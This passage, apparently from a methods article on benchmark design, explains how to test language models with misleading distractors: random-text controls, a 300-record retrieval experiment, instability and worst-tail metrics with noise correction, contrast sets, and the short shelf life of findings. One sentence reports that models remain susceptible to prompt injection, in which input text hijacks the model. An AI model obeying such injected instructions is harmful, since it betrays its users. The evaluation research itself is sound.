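How much of the loss comes from adding any document, rather than a misleading one, can change how the result should be interpreted. In the MuSiQue test by Lee and colleagues, a random document alone caused most of DeepSeek-R1's loss but hardly any of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Those random documents did not match the misleading passages in subject, so they were a looser control than the one proposed here.

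A control can also raise the score. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which some off-topic documents helped models answer. In that case, the false lead has lowered the score by more than the total drop.

Without such a control, several things can change at once. In Yandex's test of irrelevant documents in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, the four solved examples in the prompt also came with supporting documents in only one of the two conditions. The drop in score therefore combines the effects of distracting content, longer input and a different kind of example.

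### One correct record among 300

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* describes a September 2026 experiment that held context length fixed and changed only the kind of distractor. Each context had 300 records, about 20,000 tokens in total. One record held the answer and the other 299 were distractors. The model had to give the answer and cite the record it came from, which separates failing to find the record from misreading it.

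There were four kinds of distractor. If the gold record gave Peter Schmeichel's award, the distractors would be unrelated filler, other facts about football, other people's awards in the same sentence pattern, or text about other people called Schmeichel. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column shows how much the names overlap in three-letter sequences, on a scale from 0 to 1.

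| Distractors | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 (12B) | Name overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated filler | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.004 |
| Same subject, different attribute | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.005 |
| Same format, different name | 88.9 | 96.7 | about 85 | 0.010 |
| Similar name | 100 | 98.3 | about 89 | 0.317 |

Text on the same subject did no measurable harm, but records in the same format did, even though their names looked nothing like the right one. Sharing a surname mattered less, possibly because the first name still identified the right record. The comparison between the second and third rows is the useful one for a benchmark builder, because it is close to comparing a control that has no rival answer with a distractor that has one.

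The evidence is thin, however. Claude's score fell by 11.1 points (95% interval 2.8 to 22.2), which is the only statistically significant difference in the experiment. Those figures fit a sample of about 36 pairs, four of which went wrong. The service running Gemma rejected 96% of the requests, so Gemma's scores are based on very few replies.

The paper offers a mathematical reason why the kind of distractor should matter more than the length. Suppose that the model gives every record a relevance score, that the distractors' scores vary normally with standard deviation σ, and that the model loses track of the evidence as soon as one distractor scores above a threshold b. If a₀ is the accuracy without the evidence, then accuracy with N competing distractors is at most

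a₀ + (1 − a₀) × Φ(b/σ)ᴺ

Here Φ(b/σ) is the chance that a single distractor stays below the threshold. If that chance is 99.9%, all 299 distractors stay below the threshold only 74% of the time. N is the number of distractors that compete with the evidence, so filler makes the context longer without increasing N. Real models are more complicated than this, and the experiment did not measure internal scores.

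A smaller test in the same paper used the text of a novel with one fact and several decoys hidden in it. GPT-4o found the right value in all 10 trials with 100 surrounding sentences and in 24 of 30 trials with 300 to 1,000. If the number of sentences had no effect, a drop this large would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. Every wrong answer was one of the decoys, and a builder should check for the same pattern in an edited benchmark.

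### Stable averages, unstable answers

Average scores can hide much of how added text affects a model. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of meaningless text, made of random strings of three to eight letters, in front of questions from four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice exams, while Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA ask for short answers. A reliable model should have ignored the added text.

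GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by only +0.3, +0.6, 0.0 and −0.9 points on the four benchmarks, because gains on some questions nearly cancelled losses on others.

To measure this, Zhang and colleagues estimated how often the model answers each question correctly. Let sᵢ₀ be the probability of a correct answer to question i without added text, and sᵢⱼ the probability with text j. With M texts, the change for that question is

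Δᵢ = (1/M) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ − sᵢ₀

*Instability* (INS) is the average size of this change over all N questions, ignoring its direction:

INS = (1/N) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

*Worst-tail degradation* (WTD) is the average loss among the K% of questions that the text harmed most. If m is that number of questions and Δ₍₁₎ ≤ Δ₍₂₎ ≤ … are the changes in order, starting with the largest loss, then

WTD = −(1/m) × (Δ₍₁₎ + … + Δ₍ₘ₎)

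Zhang and colleagues used K = 10. Suppose one of ten questions gains 40 points, another loses 40 and the remaining eight stay the same. The average change is zero, INS is 8 points and WTD is 40.

### Subtracting the noise

Both measures come out above zero even if the added text has no effect, because each probability is estimated from a limited number of runs. Zhang and colleagues asked each question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten texts. If a model gets a question right half the time in either case, the difference between two sets of 20 runs has a standard deviation of √(0.25/20 + 0.25/20), or about 16 points, so its average absolute value is about 13 points. Noise inflates WTD more, because WTD selects the questions where chance lowered the score most.

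The correction simulates an experiment in which the added text has no effect. It draws both the simulated baseline and the simulated "added text" results from the runs without added text, then calculates INS and WTD. The average of each metric over 1,000 simulations is its noise floor, which is subtracted from the measured value. The table gives results on MMLU-Pro in percentage points. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

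| Model | Average change | INS: measured − noise | WTD: measured − noise | WTD, split runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 4.6 − 2.2 = 2.4 | 20.6 − 10.6 = 10.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.7 − 2.1 = 4.6 | 36.8 − 10.6 = 26.2 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 8.1 − 3.3 = 4.8 | 29.9 − 14.0 = 15.9 | 20.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 | 10.2 − 1.8 = 8.3 | 56.5 − 9.2 = 47.3 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 7.5 − 1.6 = 5.9 | 25.8 − 8.2 = 17.6 | 20.6 |

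About half of GPT-5.5's apparent instability was noise, but the rest was real. The last column uses a different correction, which selects the worst tenth of the questions with half of the runs and measures their loss with the other half, so bad luck in the selection does not carry over into the measurement. The two corrections agree fairly well.

Average accuracy can hide large losses on some questions, most clearly for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, but it lost about 16 to 21 points on the worst tenth of the questions. Across all eight models and four benchmarks, the highest corrected INS was 13.6 and the highest WTD was 53.2.

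The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Each model's own pattern was fairly repeatable, with an average correlation of 0.73 between two halves of its runs, so noise can't explain the differences between models. Ambiguous wording did not predict the changes. Changes tended to be larger on questions where a model was already uncertain, with a modest rank correlation of 0.21, but uncertainty did not predict their direction.

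These results mostly come from models answering without written reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reason step by step, its INS on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 and its WTD from 19.7 to 6.4. More reasoning did not always help further, and some questions were still badly affected even at GPT-5.4's high reasoning setting.

### What this asks of anyone who reports a fall

Some items will go from right to wrong after *any* addition to the context. One run before the edit and one after it can't separate those items from the ones the model got wrong because of the distractor's planted answer. Random letters contain no planted answer, so the effect of adding them serves as a baseline for distractor tests.

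Anyone who reports a drop in score should therefore run each version several times, publish gains as well as losses, and give the same figures for the control. If the control has an INS of 5 points and the edited version has 6, the false lead probably didn't cause most of the changed answers, even if the average score fell. To show which items a distractor harmed, a builder should select them using one set of runs and measure the harm using another, as in the split-run column.

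The number of items matters as much as the number of runs. In the example with 500 items, the margin was 3.6 points either way. With 100 items and the same proportions, it would be 8 points, and a true fall of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. In tests of how the order of retrieved documents affects answers, Parapar (2026), in *Lost in the Evidence?*, likewise found that small sets of questions could hide or exaggerate an effect. The solution was to draw many subsets of different sizes and find the size at which the trend stops changing. A builder can do this with an edited benchmark before paying for a large run.

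Stronger models still need repeated testing. *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), a benchmark of questions that people find easy, reports average accuracy and a stricter score that requires consistently correct answers across repeated tries and close variants. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on the first measure and 92.4% on the second. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4% and 73.7%. At the low setting, GPT-6.2 Astra's consistency score dropped to 74.3%, so a report should state the reasoning setting as well as the exact model version.

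### A fall and its absence are not equally informative

If a model's score drops with the distractors but not with the control, and its wrong answers are the planted ones, the model was not reliably doing the intended task. An unchanged score is much less conclusive, because the model could have relied on memory, a cue that the edit left in place, or a giveaway in the distractors' style instead of sound reasoning.

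A *contrast set*, a group of nearly identical items with different correct answers, can separate some of these explanations. For the Schmeichel item, the builder could add a third version in which the document on Kasper names R. Kelly Schmeichel as his father and the text on Peter no longer mentions Kasper. The rest of the context stays the same, and the gold answer becomes "World's Best Defender".

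| How the reader answers | Original | Distractor added | Father changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the father, then his award | Right | Right | Right |
| Matches "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992" | Right | Right half the time | Right half the time |
| Remembers Peter's real award | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Rejects the invented document by its style | Right | Right | Wrong |

The builder gives a model credit only if it answers all three versions correctly. A model that guesses between the two awards gets credit a quarter of the time, and one that always prefers the same document never does. The third version needs its own validity check because it goes beyond adding a distractor and changes the gold answer. A model could still pass by using a shortcut that nobody thought of, but far fewer shortcuts remain.

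A fall in score has other possible explanations besides invalid items. A model may find both awards and decline to choose, or it may follow the chain correctly and then copy from the wrong one of two similar documents. For AddDoc, a control using altered copies with no rival answer would show how much of the loss comes from confusion among near-duplicates.

Comparing falls between models is even harder, because a low original score can't fall far. GPT-4.1 had an INS of only 1.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, but it originally answered 3.8% of the questions correctly, and Zhang and colleagues caution against reading this as robustness. Dividing the losses by the number of items the model originally got right gives a fairer comparison. In the example with 500 items, that is 75/400, or 19%.

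Distractors chosen because they hurt model A reflect A's particular weak spots and unlucky runs, so they can make model B look more robust than it is. The near-zero correlations between models suggest that this bias could be large when the harm comes from general instability. It should be smaller for well-made false leads, which tend to mislead several models, as AddSent's sentences did.

### How the strongest models of late 2026 do

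Most published scores on distractors come from models that few people still use. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications, most of them journal articles, that compared language models. The median model was 474 days old when the study testing it appeared online. For publications from 2026, the median was 531 days, and 69% tested models at least a year old. The experiment with 300 records is typical in this respect, since it tested Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, which both came out in the spring of 2025. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes a more extreme case, an April 2026 paper that compared students with "generative AI" based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

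The age of a result matters less if the finding lasts, but many don't. In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (November 2, 2026), Queen and Zou retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend over the models' release dates and calculated how much of the original effect remained by September 2026. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect was left.

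| Verdict | Share of the 50 findings |
|---|---|
| Expired | 44% |
| Weakened | 34% |
| Still holds | 16% |
| Stronger than before | 6% |

Some of their results bear on distractor tests. The finding that models struggle to locate facts in the middle of a long context has expired, though it may still hold for individual models because the verdict follows the overall trend. Models still have trouble with two-hop questions and are still susceptible to prompt injection, in which text in the input carries instructions meant to hijack the model, but both problems have weakened. None of these results comes from planting a rival answer in a multi-hop context. But they suggest that newer models lose fewer points because of context length alone and still have trouble combining facts, which a good distractor could expose.

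Direct tests also suggest that misleading distractors still lowered strong models' scores in 2026, though in short contexts by far less than a year or two earlier. In tests by Tao and colleagues that year, false chains lowered the newer models' scores by about a quarter as many points as the older models' scores. In much longer contexts, even the best model, Claude Opus 5, missed about one question in six.

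GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are newer still. Their scores on *Humanity's First Exam* measure general reliability, and GPT-5.5's steady averages in July came from tests with meaningless text, so neither result shows how the leading models of December 2026 handle a well-made false lead. Given the trend, the most likely outcome is a small average drop on short contexts. To find out, a builder has to run the original, control and edited versions on the current model at the same time, because an old score on the original items is not a valid baseline for a new model.
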